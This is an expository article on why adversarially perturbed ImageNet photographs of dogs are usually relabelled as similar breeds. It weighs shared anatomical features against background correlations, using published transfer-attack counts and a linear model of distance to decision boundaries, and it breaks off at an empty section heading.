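# Adversarial confusion between similar visual classes: shared features or background correlations?

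## The confusion and its candidate explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give the wrong label. For example, a classifier might correctly label a photograph of a Siberian husky, but label it "malamute" after someone changes the pixel values by barely visible amounts. When a perturbation causes a classifier to mislabel a picture of a dog, the wrong label is usually another breed of dog.

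One explanation is that the two breeds differ only slightly in shape, colour and coat. Another is that the classifier has learned to associate each breed with particular scenery, and that the perturbation exploits this association. Both explanations are plausible, and they are hard to tell apart.

### From pixels to a wrong label

A classifier computes a raw score, the logit, for every class and labels the image with the class that has the highest logit. If the husky photograph scores 14.0 for husky and 13.1 for malamute, the logit gap is 0.9. Under the usual conversion of logits into probabilities, the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the power of the gap, so husky is about 2.5 times as probable as malamute. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images on which they tie for the highest logit. An attack succeeds when it moves the photograph across a boundary.

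Experiments limit how much the photograph may change. Researchers measure this limit, called the perturbation budget ε, mainly with two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. An ℓ∞ budget therefore favours faint changes spread over both the dog and the background, while an ℓ2 budget allows stronger changes in a few places.

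Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, used a standard attack for each norm. Projected gradient descent, the ℓ∞ attack, calculates how the score for a chosen label responds to each pixel value, moves every value one small step in the direction that favours that label, and clips the result back into the budget. They allowed 50 such steps and an ε of 38/255, about 15% of the full range, which is generous; they wanted many examples that would work on more than one model. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks instead for a perturbation Δ that minimises

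‖Δ‖₂² + max( max over i ≠ c of zᵢ − z_c , −κ )

where c is the label the attacker wants and the z's are the logits of the altered image. The first term keeps the perturbation short. The second is a logit gap, which shrinks as malamute catches up with its strongest rival and then turns negative. Once malamute leads by κ, which Ozbulak and colleagues set at 20, a larger lead brings no further benefit.

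A targeted attack aims at a chosen label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the resulting label depends more on the classifier than on the attacker's choice. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tests it on another. Ozbulak and colleagues count a transfer as targeted if the second model also returns the chosen label, and as untargeted if it returns a different wrong label. For example, a perturbation aimed at "teapot" on one network may produce "malamute" on another, a label the attacker did not choose.

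### ImageNet and its dogs

Most experiments on this subject use ImageNet-1k, a dataset from 2012 with 1,000 classes, over a million training images and 50,000 validation images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of meanings. The builders collected pictures from the web under each class name, and crowd workers then confirmed or rejected the label. The workers did not see neighbouring classes as alternatives, so someone looking at a malamute under the heading "Siberian husky" could only answer yes or no.

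Dog breeds make up more than a tenth of the dataset. Kisel and colleagues think this imbalance reflects dog owners more than the world at large. Studies count the dog classes differently. Ozbulak and colleagues count 130 classes under "canine", a WordNet branch that includes wolves, foxes and other wild relatives as well as domestic breeds. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) lists 109 under "dog", which leaves out the wild species and a few breeds, such as the boxer and the dalmatian. Other papers give totals in between, so any percentage of errors "among dogs" depends on which classes the study counted.

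The category "dog" is also a coarse measure of similarity. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) divides the breeds into smaller groups by resemblance, including a six-class husky group that contains the Siberian husky, the malamute and the Eskimo dog. The groups overlap, and the French bulldog belongs both to the group with the pugs and boxers and to a group of 31 toy dogs. A husky misclassified as a malamute and a husky misclassified as a Chihuahua both count as confusions among dogs, but they call for rather different explanations.

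### Core, spurious and non-robust features

A core feature is a property of the object that makes it a member of its class, such as the shape of a husky's ears. A spurious feature predicts the label in the data but does not define the class, such as the snow behind the dog. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), who built the *Spawrious* test images around dog breeds and their backgrounds, call a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier uses it to identify the class. The wider sense is more convenient here because the point in dispute is whether classifiers rely on the snow.

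A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Whether a feature is robust is separate from whether it is spurious, although people often equate non-robust with spurious in loose talk about adversarial examples. A snowfield in the background is spurious, but it is large and plainly visible, and no perturbation within a small budget will turn it into a lawn. A faint regularity in the fur may belong to the animal and differ reliably between two breeds, yet an imperceptible perturbation may reverse it.

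Knowing where a perturbation is does not establish which features it alters, or vice versa. A sled harness is a spurious feature even though it lies on the dog. A perturbation confined to the sky's pixels may have nothing to do with sky features, since it can add a faint fur-like pattern there.

### Four candidate explanations

The simplest explanation is that the animals look alike. Huskies and malamutes share pointed ears, a facial mask, a thick coat and a similar build, so a classifier that relies on the dog's appearance has little to distinguish them by, and a small perturbation is enough to change its prediction. Changing the prediction from husky to teapot would require overriding far more evidence. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examines this pair of breeds. Its pictures of the six concepts that contribute most to "Siberian husky" show noses, eyes, fur and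 pointed ears, and the corresponding pictures for the malamute look so similar that they cannot explain why the network predicts one breed rather than the other.

The same work also provides evidence for the background explanation, which holds that each breed has typical surroundings that an attack can exploit. Across sixty images, pasting a person into the lower right corner reduced the average husky score from 0.377 to 0.265 and raised the malamute score from 0.203 to 0.265, making the two equal. A blank patch in the same place reduced both scores slightly, to 0.342 and 0.189, so covering part of the picture does not account for the shift. A cue outside the dog can therefore help the network separate these two breeds. However, a pasted person is a large, visible change, so the result does not show that a faint perturbation works by imitating such a cue.

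Another possible explanation is that the perturbation uses patterns that predict the breed in photographs but that people do not notice. This explains well why a change invisible to a person can have such a large effect on the label. It does not by itself explain why the new label would be a similar breed. For that, one would have to assume that the unnoticed patterns are also more alike in similar breeds, or easier to convert into one another. The patterns could be in the coat or in the background, so this explanation can be combined with either of those above.

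Finally, the labels may cause some of the confusion. If one in ten training photographs of a given appearance were labelled "malamute" and the other nine "husky", a classifier that matched those frequencies would show a logit gap of only log 9, about 2.2, however different the two breeds were. Some labels are ambiguous in this way. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found 797 validation images that also occur in the training set, all under different labels. Most of these show either several valid objects or hard cases such as two similar dog breeds. They also accepted "Eskimo dog" as a correct label for all Siberian huskies and malamutes, because they decided that both breeds are Eskimo dogs as well.

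It is less clear how much this explains. In the largest recent re-annotation, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) judged about 12% of the original validation labels incorrect and found that a third of the images deserve more than one label. Those figures cover all 1,000 classes, and they make no claim about the training set, from which classifiers learn. When the same group earlier re-labelled 625 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), they left out most fine-grained wildlife as too hard for annotators without expert knowledge but kept the dog breeds, which suggests they thought the breeds were manageable. Even the lenient rules of Vasudevan and colleagues do not merge husky with malamute, so the mistake in the opening example would still count as an error.

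### Similar breeds in similar places

These explanations would be easier to test if breeds that look alike lived in different places. Often they do not. Sled dogs resemble one another, and people photograph them in snow. A little probability theory shows why this causes trouble. Let h stand for husky, m for malamute, a for the appearance of the animal and b for the background, and suppose that, within a breed, appearance and background vary independently. For a classifier that had matched the frequencies in its training data exactly, the logit gap would then be

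log [P(a|h) / P(a|m)] + log [P(b|h) / P(b|m)] + log [P(h) / P(m)]

If the two breeds have similar numbers of photographs, the last term is close to zero, which leaves the sum of one term for the animal and one for the background. No real network follows the formula exactly, and an image's distance from the boundary also depends on how steeply the gap changes with the pixels, but the formula shows the confound. Both terms are probably small between a husky and a malamute, and large between a husky and a Chihuahua. Errors that land on the malamute therefore indicate that the sum is small, which both explanations predict.

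In the formula, "background correlation" can mean either a background that both breeds share or one that is more common with one breed. If snow appears in 60% of husky photographs and 60% of malamute photographs, the background term for a snowy picture is log 1, which is zero. The shared background makes the breeds look alike, but altering the classifier's response to snow would not change its prediction from one to the other. If the figures were 60% and 20%, the term would be log 3, about 1.1, which is more than the whole gap of 0.9 in the opening example. An attack could then exploit the classifier's response to snow, but the same difference in background also pushes the two breeds further apart in typical photographs, such as one of a husky in snow.

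*Spawrious* contains both arrangements, with synthetic pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis in six settings. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background. For example, 97% of bulldog images in one training set and 87% in another show a jungle, and no other breed appears there. In the many-to-many version, bulldogs and dachshunds share desert and jungle in equal proportion, while the other two breeds share a different pair of settings. A desert therefore rules out Labradors and corgis but leaves bulldogs and dachshunds equally likely. Lynch and colleagues stress that the many-to-many structure is not an accumulation of one-to-one links. The difference is decisive here because a background shared by a group of breeds can keep errors within that group but cannot single out one breed in it.

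Sorting errors by the label the model wrongly predicted does not remove the confound. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed all 378 genuine mistakes that a large classifier made on a set of unperturbed images. They classed 64% as fine-grained, meaning that the model confused two similar things, and 13.8% as spurious correlations. The second figure does not measure how much backgrounds matter, because they count a mistake as spurious only if the predicted object is not plausibly in the picture or does not resemble the true one. A husky mistaken for a malamute because of the snow would meet neither condition and would be classed as fine-grained.

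### Three questions in one

Asking why a perturbed husky becomes a malamute combines three questions, and evidence on one of them often passes for evidence on another.

Any explanation of why attacks succeed at all must also apply to images other than dogs. Ozbulak and colleagues produced 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred between models, and 119,957 of them started from pictures of artifacts. Non-robust features are a candidate explanation, but resemblance between breeds explains at most why some attacks need a smaller budget.

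When a canine is mislabelled, the wrong label is another canine about 85% of the time. If wrong labels were spread at random over the other 999 classes, the share would be about 13%. Features common to dogs could explain the difference, and so could things that often appear in photos with them, such as lawns, leads and sofas. An experiment showing that classifiers use grass to recognise dogs would be relevant to choosing between these explanations.

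A background common to all canines, such as grass, could explain why a husky is mistaken for another canine. It would not explain why the label is "malamute", because it doesn't distinguish between the 129 remaining candidates. Snow is somewhat more informative, since it favours the sled dogs and so might reduce the candidates to the husky group. Within that group, snow can favour the malamute only if malamutes and huskies differ in how often they appear in snow, or in what else appears there with them. Object features don't have this restriction, because the malamute resembles the husky more closely than most other dogs do. The background explanation therefore needs more evidence to account for the choice of breed than for the choice of a dog.

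## Counts of where attacked images land

The claim that an attacked dog usually becomes another dog rests mainly on a count by Ozbulak and colleagues. They used the 19,025 ImageNet validation images (about 38% of the set) that all seven of their networks labelled correctly. Five of the networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. The other two are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The team generated perturbations with each network and tested them on the other six.

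Of the 289,244 transfers, 173,549 came from projected gradient descent (PGD) and 115,695 from the Carlini–Wagner attack. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was already among the top five for the unaltered photograph. The correct label ranked first, so the new label was one of the next four, out of 999 possible wrong labels. The text also reports this result as a count of 215,717, which would be 74.6% of the total. The count is probably an error, because the separate rates for the two attacks, 71.5% and 70.5%, are consistent with 71.1%.

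Of the 53,294 transfers from canine photographs, 45,089 (84.6%) ended in another canine class. The rate was 85.7% for PGD and 83.2% for Carlini–Wagner. Across receiving networks, it ranged from 80.2% for SqueezeNet to 91.0% for DenseNet-121, and was 88.4% for the larger transformer. SqueezeNet received 26% of the canine transfers, but weighting all seven networks equally gives a rate of 85.7%, so the result does not depend on one easily fooled model. Canine photographs also produced more transfers each, averaging 21 against 14 for other photographs.

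### What the count includes

To make these images for *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) picked a random target class for each photograph and tried up to five targets if an attack failed. At every step they checked whether any of the other six networks had changed its label, and saved the smallest perturbation that had this effect.

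Targets were drawn at random, so the target for a dog photograph was another canine only about 13% of the time, yet the receiving network returned a canine label in 85% of the transfers. The label returned therefore depended much more on the photograph and the receiving network than on the target label. However, saving the smallest successful perturbation favours nearby labels. A longer attack on the same photograph might have moved it past the other breeds to a more distant label.

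The count also excludes results on the network for which the team computed each perturbation, where the attack optimized directly for its random target. It leaves out a third attack, a variant of PGD with momentum, which produced another 535,775 transfers in the companion paper. It also excludes every photograph that any of the seven networks misclassified before the attack, which probably removes many of the most ambiguous dogs.

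Some of the counted breed swaps may be errors that any comparable damage to the picture would have caused. Ozbulak and colleagues limited perturbations to 38/255 because they found those of 45/255 and above excessive. When they applied ordinary noise and contrast changes within the same limit, 9,615 of the 19,025 photographs, about half, changed label on at least one network. Adversarial perturbations of these photographs transferred far more often than perturbations of the rest.

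### Comparison with chance

The observed rate for canines is about 6.6 times the 12.9% expected if wrong labels were spread evenly across all the other classes. The same calculation for other groups in Ozbulak and colleagues' data gives mixed results.

| Group | Classes | Stayed in the group | Expected by chance | Rate relative to chance | Odds relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 | 37 |
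| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 | 40 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 14 | 32 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 43 | 87 |
| Arachnids | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% | 65 | 136 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Canines have the highest raw rate of any group narrower than mammals, but not the largest excess over chance. The ratio in the fifth column puts them at some disadvantage, because a group that would receive 12.9% of errors by chance can have a rate at most 7.7 times chance. The last column avoids this ceiling by comparing odds (the number of images that stayed in the group divided by the number that left). On that measure, canines are about level with birds and wheeled vehicles, and well below felines and arachnids. Dogs are convenient for studying within-group confusion because ImageNet has so many of them, but other groups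 show the same tendency.

Devices are the most useful comparison for canines because the two groups are almost the same size. Only a third of attacked device images stayed within the device classes, so group size explains little of the canine figure. Canines resemble one another much more than devices do, which fits the object-feature explanation. But people also photograph dogs in a narrower range of places than they do devices, which fits the background explanation.

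Errors are not spread evenly across classes. Among these examples, the attacked images misclassified as dogs were mainly ones already close to dogs, rather than images of every kind. Of the 119,957 attacked images of artifacts (ImageNet's man-made objects) that transferred, 107,081 were classified as another artifact. At most 10.7% can have been classified as canines, which is less than the 13% expected by chance.

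The share that moved to a runner-up varies much less between groups, at 75.7% for canines and 70.2% for artifacts. Whatever an attacked image shows, it tends to move to a class the network already ranked highly, and for a dog most of the highly ranked alternatives are other dogs. Attacked canines also show some tendency to move to other canines ranked below the first few alternatives. On the smaller transformer, 85.7% of attacked canines were classified as other canines but only 64.0% moved to a runner-up, so at least 21.7% moved to a canine class further down the ranking.

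### How the attack's objective affects the destination

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, compared seven attacks on four convolutional networks, using 10,000 correctly labelled validation images. For attacks with a fixed budget, they used 10/255, about a quarter of the budget above. They supplemented the usual measure of success, the fooling rate (the share of images whose label changes), with three measures that take account of the new label.

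Fooling rate at rank K, written FR@K, is the share of images whose original label drops out of the network's top K. If a perturbed husky photograph now scores highest for malamute and second-highest for husky, it counts as fooled at K = 1 but not at K = 2. The measure of semantic confusion counts a change only if the old and new labels are far apart in WordNet. It uses the Wu–Palmer similarity

2 d(s) / (d(a) + d(b))

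where d is a label's depth in the hierarchy and s is the deepest category that contains both labels a and b. A change counts when the similarity is below 0.7, as it is for about 95% of all pairs of classes. The measure of visual confusion replaces WordNet with the network's final layer, which holds a vector of weights W for each class. The similarity of classes i and j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

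Wᵢ·Wⱼ / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖)

and a change counts when this is below 0.1.

The attacks differed widely on these measures. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so it crosses the nearest decision boundary. In almost every case it swapped the top two labels, and in 10,000 images it never pushed the original label below third place. The area under the FR@K curve, which summarizes how far an attack demotes the original label, was 0.02 for DeepFool on all four networks. It was between 0.68 and 0.83 for PGD, which here lowered the score of the correct class without targeting a particular replacement. DeepFool also caused little semantic confusion, as did the version of the Carlini–Wagner attack tested.

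Mopuri and colleagues separately tested one network, GoogLeNet, on 800 validation images of dogs from 117 breeds. For attacks computed separately for each image, they describe the share of images classified as another breed as "significantly high". Their conclusion attributes "significant fooling (> 85%)" to PGD through confusion among fine-grained categories. This could mean that more than 85% of the dog images were classified as another breed, or that PGD changed more than 85% of labels and did so largely within fine-grained categories. The sentence also cites the chart of semantic confusion over all classes rather than the chart of dog images, which would contain the relevant percentages. The agreement with the 84.6% above is suggestive, but it does not independently confirm that number.

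An attack can push the correct label far down the ranking even if the new top label is another dog breed. The dataset has 117 breeds, so a husky label could fall to hundredth place with only other dogs above it.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the labels of most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). The one they computed for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of validation labels within a budget of 10/255. For each class, they recorded the label that most of its perturbed images received. The classes formed separate clusters, and most classes in a cluster went to the same label. One cluster contained the great grey owl, the platypus, the leopard, the digital clock and the space shuttle. Mopuri and colleagues found that the labels GoogLeNet gave under such a perturbation covered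 only 17% of the classes.

In the nine examples that open the paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, eight of the perturbed pictures have dog-breed labels, although only one of the originals showed a dog. Similarity to the original photograph cannot account for that cluster. They suggest that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, and several of those labels may be dogs. A husky that becomes a Labrador under a universal perturbation may therefore get its new label more from the perturbation than from anything the two breeds share. Mopuri and colleagues found that universal perturbations also produced confusion among breeds, but that confusion is poor evidence that the breeds resemble each other.

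### Attacks on distant classes

An attacker can also choose a dissimilar class deliberately. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did so in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* because they found the usual errors dull. On a dataset with 1,000 classes, they wrote, attacks that merely lower the correct score can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", and their example was one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. Their alternative was to aim at the class y that the network considered least likely for the original image X₀, with the same kind of clipped steps as in a PGD attack on a chosen label:

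Xₙ₊₁ = Clip( Xₙ + α · sign ∇ log p(y | Xₙ) )

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The step size α was 1/255, and the attack took 20 steps for a budget of 16/255. For an image of a dog, the least likely class might be an aeroplane.

On Inception v3, a convolutional network, this method made the network misclassify most of the 50,000 validation images, even at relatively small budgets. That result doesn't show how often the network chose the least likely label. In a comparison by Mopuri and colleagues, an attack of this type caused the most semantic confusion of all the attacks computed for individual images, so many of the new labels must have been far in meaning from the originals.

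If a small perturbation can change a classifier's label for an image of a dog to a class that shares neither the dog's anatomy nor its habitat, then similarity between animals or backgrounds can explain only which wrong label needs the smallest perturbation, and therefore which one appears when the attacker doesn't choose a target.

Distant labels do require larger perturbations. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares targeted with untargeted perturbations on two image collections, VegSeed and Food-30. The mean squared change was 2.2 to 3.8 times as large for targeted perturbations on average, depending on the collection and resolution, so they were roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long. In the worst case, the ratio of squared changes reached 6.25. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*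 (2025) reports that similarity between class names can help predict which targets will be hard to reach. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave the best predictions for distant targets, ahead of WordNet. But captions and pictures record settings as well as objects, so CLIP may rate two breeds as similar partly because they appear in the same places.

Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how large a perturbation is needed to move an image out of its group in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*. They trained one network to sort photographs into eight broad groups, including dogs, and separate networks to identify the fine class within each group. DeepFool needed a perturbation averaging only 0.45% of the image's ℓ2 norm to change the broad group, and 0.20% to change only the fine class. For PGD, the figures were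 2.6% and 0.8%. Part of this difference may come from the networks, since the broad classifier was 96% accurate and the fine ones between 78% and 90%. The averages also cover all eight groups, not just dogs.

### Neighbouring classes that are not similar objects

The class that a network ranks second can be a very different kind of thing. Under DeepFool, GoogLeNet confused brain coral with jackfruit, which are far apart in WordNet but share a bumpy surface. Mopuri and colleagues also give two examples in which they think the surroundings were responsible. A picture of a yurt was classified as "alp", and they point to the sky and landscape the two classes share. A picture of eggnog was classified as "mixing bowl", because eggnog almost always appears in a bowl. The similarity between the weight vectors was 0.137 for yurt and alp and 0.25 for eggnog and mixing bowl, while 95% of pairs score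 below 0.1.

These examples were hand-picked, and they support the background explanation less than they seem to. Mopuri and colleagues note that a yurt is also shaped somewhat like a mountain. The eggnog photograph contains a bowl, so "mixing bowl" may be a defensible second label. The examples do show that the measure of "visual" similarity does not measure how alike two objects look. A class's weight vector reflects whatever helped the network recognise that class in training. If snow helped it recognise both huskies and malamutes, snow would bring their vectors closer together, just as pointed ears would.

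In the transfer data, only 15.4% of attacked canine images received a label outside the canine group, so labels for a dog's surroundings made up at most that share. An attack that made a network respond to the setting instead of the animal would probably produce such labels fairly often, because ImageNet has classes for some of the things that surround dogs, such as the dogsled. The low figure is evidence against the idea that attacks mostly make the scenery outweigh the dog, though scenery may still help the network choose between breeds.

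### Unperturbed photographs and doubtful labels

Networks also confuse similar classes on unattacked images. Fine-grained errors made up 64% of the mistakes on unperturbed images that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed. If attacks only trigger confusions that a network is already prone to, attacked images should land in the same classes as its ordinary errors. The move to runner-up classes suggests that they do. A direct comparison would require the share of ordinary errors on dog photographs that land on another dog. The transfer data cannot provide that share, because the selection removed every photograph that any of the seven networks had misclassified. Another comparison would be whether noise sends the fragile photographs to the same breeds as the attacks did. If it does, the choice of breed would need no explanation specific to adversarial perturbations.

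Newer models seem to share some of the confusions of conventional ImageNet classifiers, despite quite different training. Kisel and colleagues gave vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, a multiple-choice test with four class names per photograph. Accuracy was 10–15% lower when the wrong options were classes that a conventional classifier often confuses with the right one than when they were chosen at random. The test covered 625 classes, including the dog breeds, so it does not isolate the dogs. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) does not isolate them either, because it reports how far CLIP's mistakes lie from the correct label in the class hierarchy as an average over all of ImageNet.

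Nobody appears to have counted which classes attacked images land in for the leading classifiers and vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. The 84.6% figure describes networks available in 2021. It was no lower for the two transformers than for the older designs, which is some reason to expect the pattern to persist in newer models.

Doubtful labels can make a correct answer look like an error in these counts. Vasudevan and colleagues accept "Eskimo dog" for any husky or malamute, so an attack that changes a classifier's answer for a husky to "Eskimo dog" would be a success in the transfer data, but the new answer would be correct under their rules. A photograph of two dogs of different breeds raises the same difficulty. Labels can also be wrong. On single-label images where the new annotation by Volkov and colleagues contradicts the original label, the strongest conventional classifier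 they tested, EVA-02, gave the new label only 36% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 46% of the time. An attack that moved such an image from its old label to the corrected one would have corrected the classifier's answer.

Wrong validation labels are unlikely to explain much of the canine figure. About 12% of validation labels are wrong across all classes, and requiring seven networks to agree with the original label probably removed many of those images. If 12% of the remaining dogs were mislabelled, and every attack on them landed on the true breed, they would contribute 12 percentage points, assuming they transferred as often as other dogs. That would leave more than 70 points to explain. Ambiguous labels in the training set could matter more, because they narrow the logit gap between two breeds before any attack begins.

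### Whether a breed swap should count as a success

Researchers disagree about whether to count these errors as successful attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues consider many of them plausible misclassifications, and ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. Excluding cases where one canine class is mistaken for another would reduce the successful attacks on canine images from 53,294 to 8,205, and the total for all classes by 16%.

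The argument for counting swaps between similar breeds as successful attacks is that the perturbation has not changed the dog. The network had enough evidence to label the original photograph correctly, and its answer changed because of something that carries no information about the breed. Mopuri and colleagues agree that all label changes are equal from the standpoint of robustness. Their objection is practical. Two attacks can have the same fooling rate even if one only swaps neighbouring labels and the other turns dogs into vehicles, and someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs to know which kind of error an attack causes.

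*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proposes a measure of robustness that requires less stability between nearby classes than between distant ones. Confusing an English foxhound with a fire truck therefore lowers a classifier's score more than confusing it with an Irish wolfhound.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the cost of an error is explicit. For a photograph of class i, the expected cost of an attack is

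Σⱼ P(j) · c(i, j)

where P(j) is the probability that the attacked image receives label j, and c(i, j) is the cost of that mistake. The fooling rate sets c to 1 for every wrong label. The measure of semantic confusion sets it to 0 for labels that are close in WordNet and to 1 for the rest. Neither choice is right in general. An app that sorts holiday photographs can tolerate a husky labelled as a malamute, while an official who enforces a ban on certain breeds cannot. Distance in WordNet is also an unreliable guide to harm, since two mushrooms can be close relatives although only one is safe to eat.

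Swaps between similar breeds are evidence about why a model confuses them, regardless of how serious the mistakes are. An experimenter who targets only the least likely class, or discards swaps to similar classes as uninteresting, loses the cases that could show what the two breeds have in common.

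## Theory: how far an image lies from a similar class

Classifiers mostly mistake attacked dog images for other breeds, so the decision boundary nearest to a husky photograph is probably the one between huskies and another breed. Whether the breeds' similarity explains this closeness depends on what determines the distance to the boundary. For a classifier with linear scores, that distance has an exact formula.

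### The distance to a boundary

Suppose a classifier computes the score of class k as z_k = w_k·x + b_k, where x is the list of input values, w_k is a list of weights, one per value, and b_k is a constant. The logit gap between k and a rival class j is then

g = (w_k − w_j)·x + b_k − b_j

Adding a perturbation δ changes the gap by (w_k − w_j)·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most ‖w_k − w_j‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, so no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

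d₂ = g / ‖w_k − w_j‖₂

can close the gap. A perturbation of exactly this length closes it if it points along w_j − w_k, at right angles to the boundary.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best an attacker can do is to move every value by the full ε in whichever direction reduces the gap. Together these moves reduce it by ε times the sum of the absolute weight differences, which is the ℓ1 norm, so

d∞ = g / ‖w_k − w_j‖₁

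The nearest class is the one with the smallest ratio, which may not be the one with the smallest gap. For classes further away, the formula gives only a minimum distance, because a third class may have the highest score at the point where k and j tie.

Two similar classes have similar weights, so they tend to get similar scores, which makes the numerator of the ratio small. But similar weights also make the denominator small, which increases the distance. A similar class is therefore not necessarily the nearest.

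### A husky, a malamute and a truck

An example with three features shows both outcomes. The first feature is general evidence of a dog. The second is positive for husky markings and negative for malamute markings. The third is evidence of a truck. The weights are (4, 1, 0) for husky, (4, −1, 0) for malamute and (0, 0, 4) for truck, with no constant terms.

| Photograph | Scores: husky, malamute, truck | ℓ2 distance to malamute | ℓ2 distance to truck | ℓ∞ distance to malamute | ℓ∞ distance to truck |
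|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.3, 0) | 4.3, 3.7, 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| (1, 0.6, 0) | 4.6, 3.4, 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 5, 3, 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

For the first photograph, the gap to malamute is 0.6 and the weight difference is (0, 2, 0), which gives a distance of 0.6/2 = 0.30. The gap to truck is 4.3 and the weight difference is (4, 1, −4), with a norm of √33, or about 5.7, so the distance is 0.75. This dog has only faint husky markings, and it is much closer to malamute than to truck.

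The dog in the last photograph has strong husky markings. Malamute still has the second-highest score, but the image is now closer to truck, at a distance of 0.87 against 1.00 for malamute. The score gap is larger for truck, but an attacker can close it by changing three features at once, whereas only one feature separates the two breeds.

The class nearest to the middle photograph is malamute under ℓ2 but truck under ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every feature by the full budget, so it favours classes that differ from the original in many features. Counts of the classes assigned to attacked images are therefore comparable only if the attacks used the same norm.

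### Why shared features matter although they cancel

Husky and malamute both have a weight of 4 on the dog feature, so subtracting one set of weights from the other cancels it. In general, if two classes have weights s + u_k and s + u_j, where s is the part they share, the difference is u_k − u_j. Making the dog in the first photograph five times as obvious would raise the distance to truck from 0.75 to about 3.5, but the distance to malamute would stay at 0.30.

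The smallest perturbation that changes the first photograph's classification to malamute is (0, −0.3, 0). It removes the husky markings and leaves the evidence of a dog unchanged. The smallest perturbation that changes the classification to truck is roughly (−0.52, −0.13, +0.52), which mainly removes evidence of a dog and adds evidence of a truck.

So an attack that changes one breed into another alters the features that distinguish the breeds. Shared features matter because the attacker can leave them unchanged. We shouldn't expect to find ears and muzzles in the perturbation just because both breeds have them, and their absence isn't evidence against the object-feature explanation.

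Without constants, the distance is the length of the photograph's projection onto the weight difference, which measures how much of the distinguishing feature the photograph contains. The logit gap equals this length multiplied by the norm of the weight difference, so dividing the gap by the norm leaves the length. In the table, the ℓ2 distance to malamute is the second coordinate. Doubling the classifier's weights on that feature would double the logit gap without moving the boundary. Under these assumptions, two breeds are close when their photographs differ little in the features that separate them.

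### Adding snow

Suppose the classifier has also learned to associate snow with huskies. A fourth feature measures snow relative to an average photograph, with a weight of +0.5 for husky, −0.5 for malamute and 0 for truck. The difference between the two breeds' weight vectors becomes (0, 2, 0, 1), whose norm is √5, or about 2.24.

For the first dog against an average background, (1, 0.3, 0, 0), the gap is still 0.6, but the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.27 because the attacker can now change a second feature. If the photograph contains snow at a level of 0.4, the gap rises to 1.0 and the distance to 0.45, so the same background cue makes the image harder to attack. The two effects cancel at a snow level of about 0.07, where the distance is again 0.30.

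A husky on grass is easier to attack. At a snow level of −0.4, the gap is only 0.2 and the distance is 0.09, and below −0.6 the classifier misclassifies the dog as a malamute without any attack. A background correlation therefore makes typical photographs harder to attack and unusual ones easier. Its effect on average robustness depends on the proportion of each in the test.

The smallest ℓ2 perturbation of the snowy photograph is (0, −0.4, 0, −0.2). The snow feature accounts for a fifth of the reduction in the gap and the markings for the rest, because each feature contributes in proportion to the square of its weight difference. Under ℓ∞, each contributes in proportion to the weight difference itself, so snow would account for a third. Weak cues, including those in the background, therefore matter more in ℓ∞ attacks than in ℓ2 attacks.

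All this assumes that snow favours one breed. If both breeds had a weight of +0.5 on it, snow would cancel just as the dog feature does, and the distance between the breeds would stay at 0.30 at any snow level. Only the distance to truck would rise, from 0.75 to 0.78 at a snow level of 0.4.

### From linear scores to deep networks

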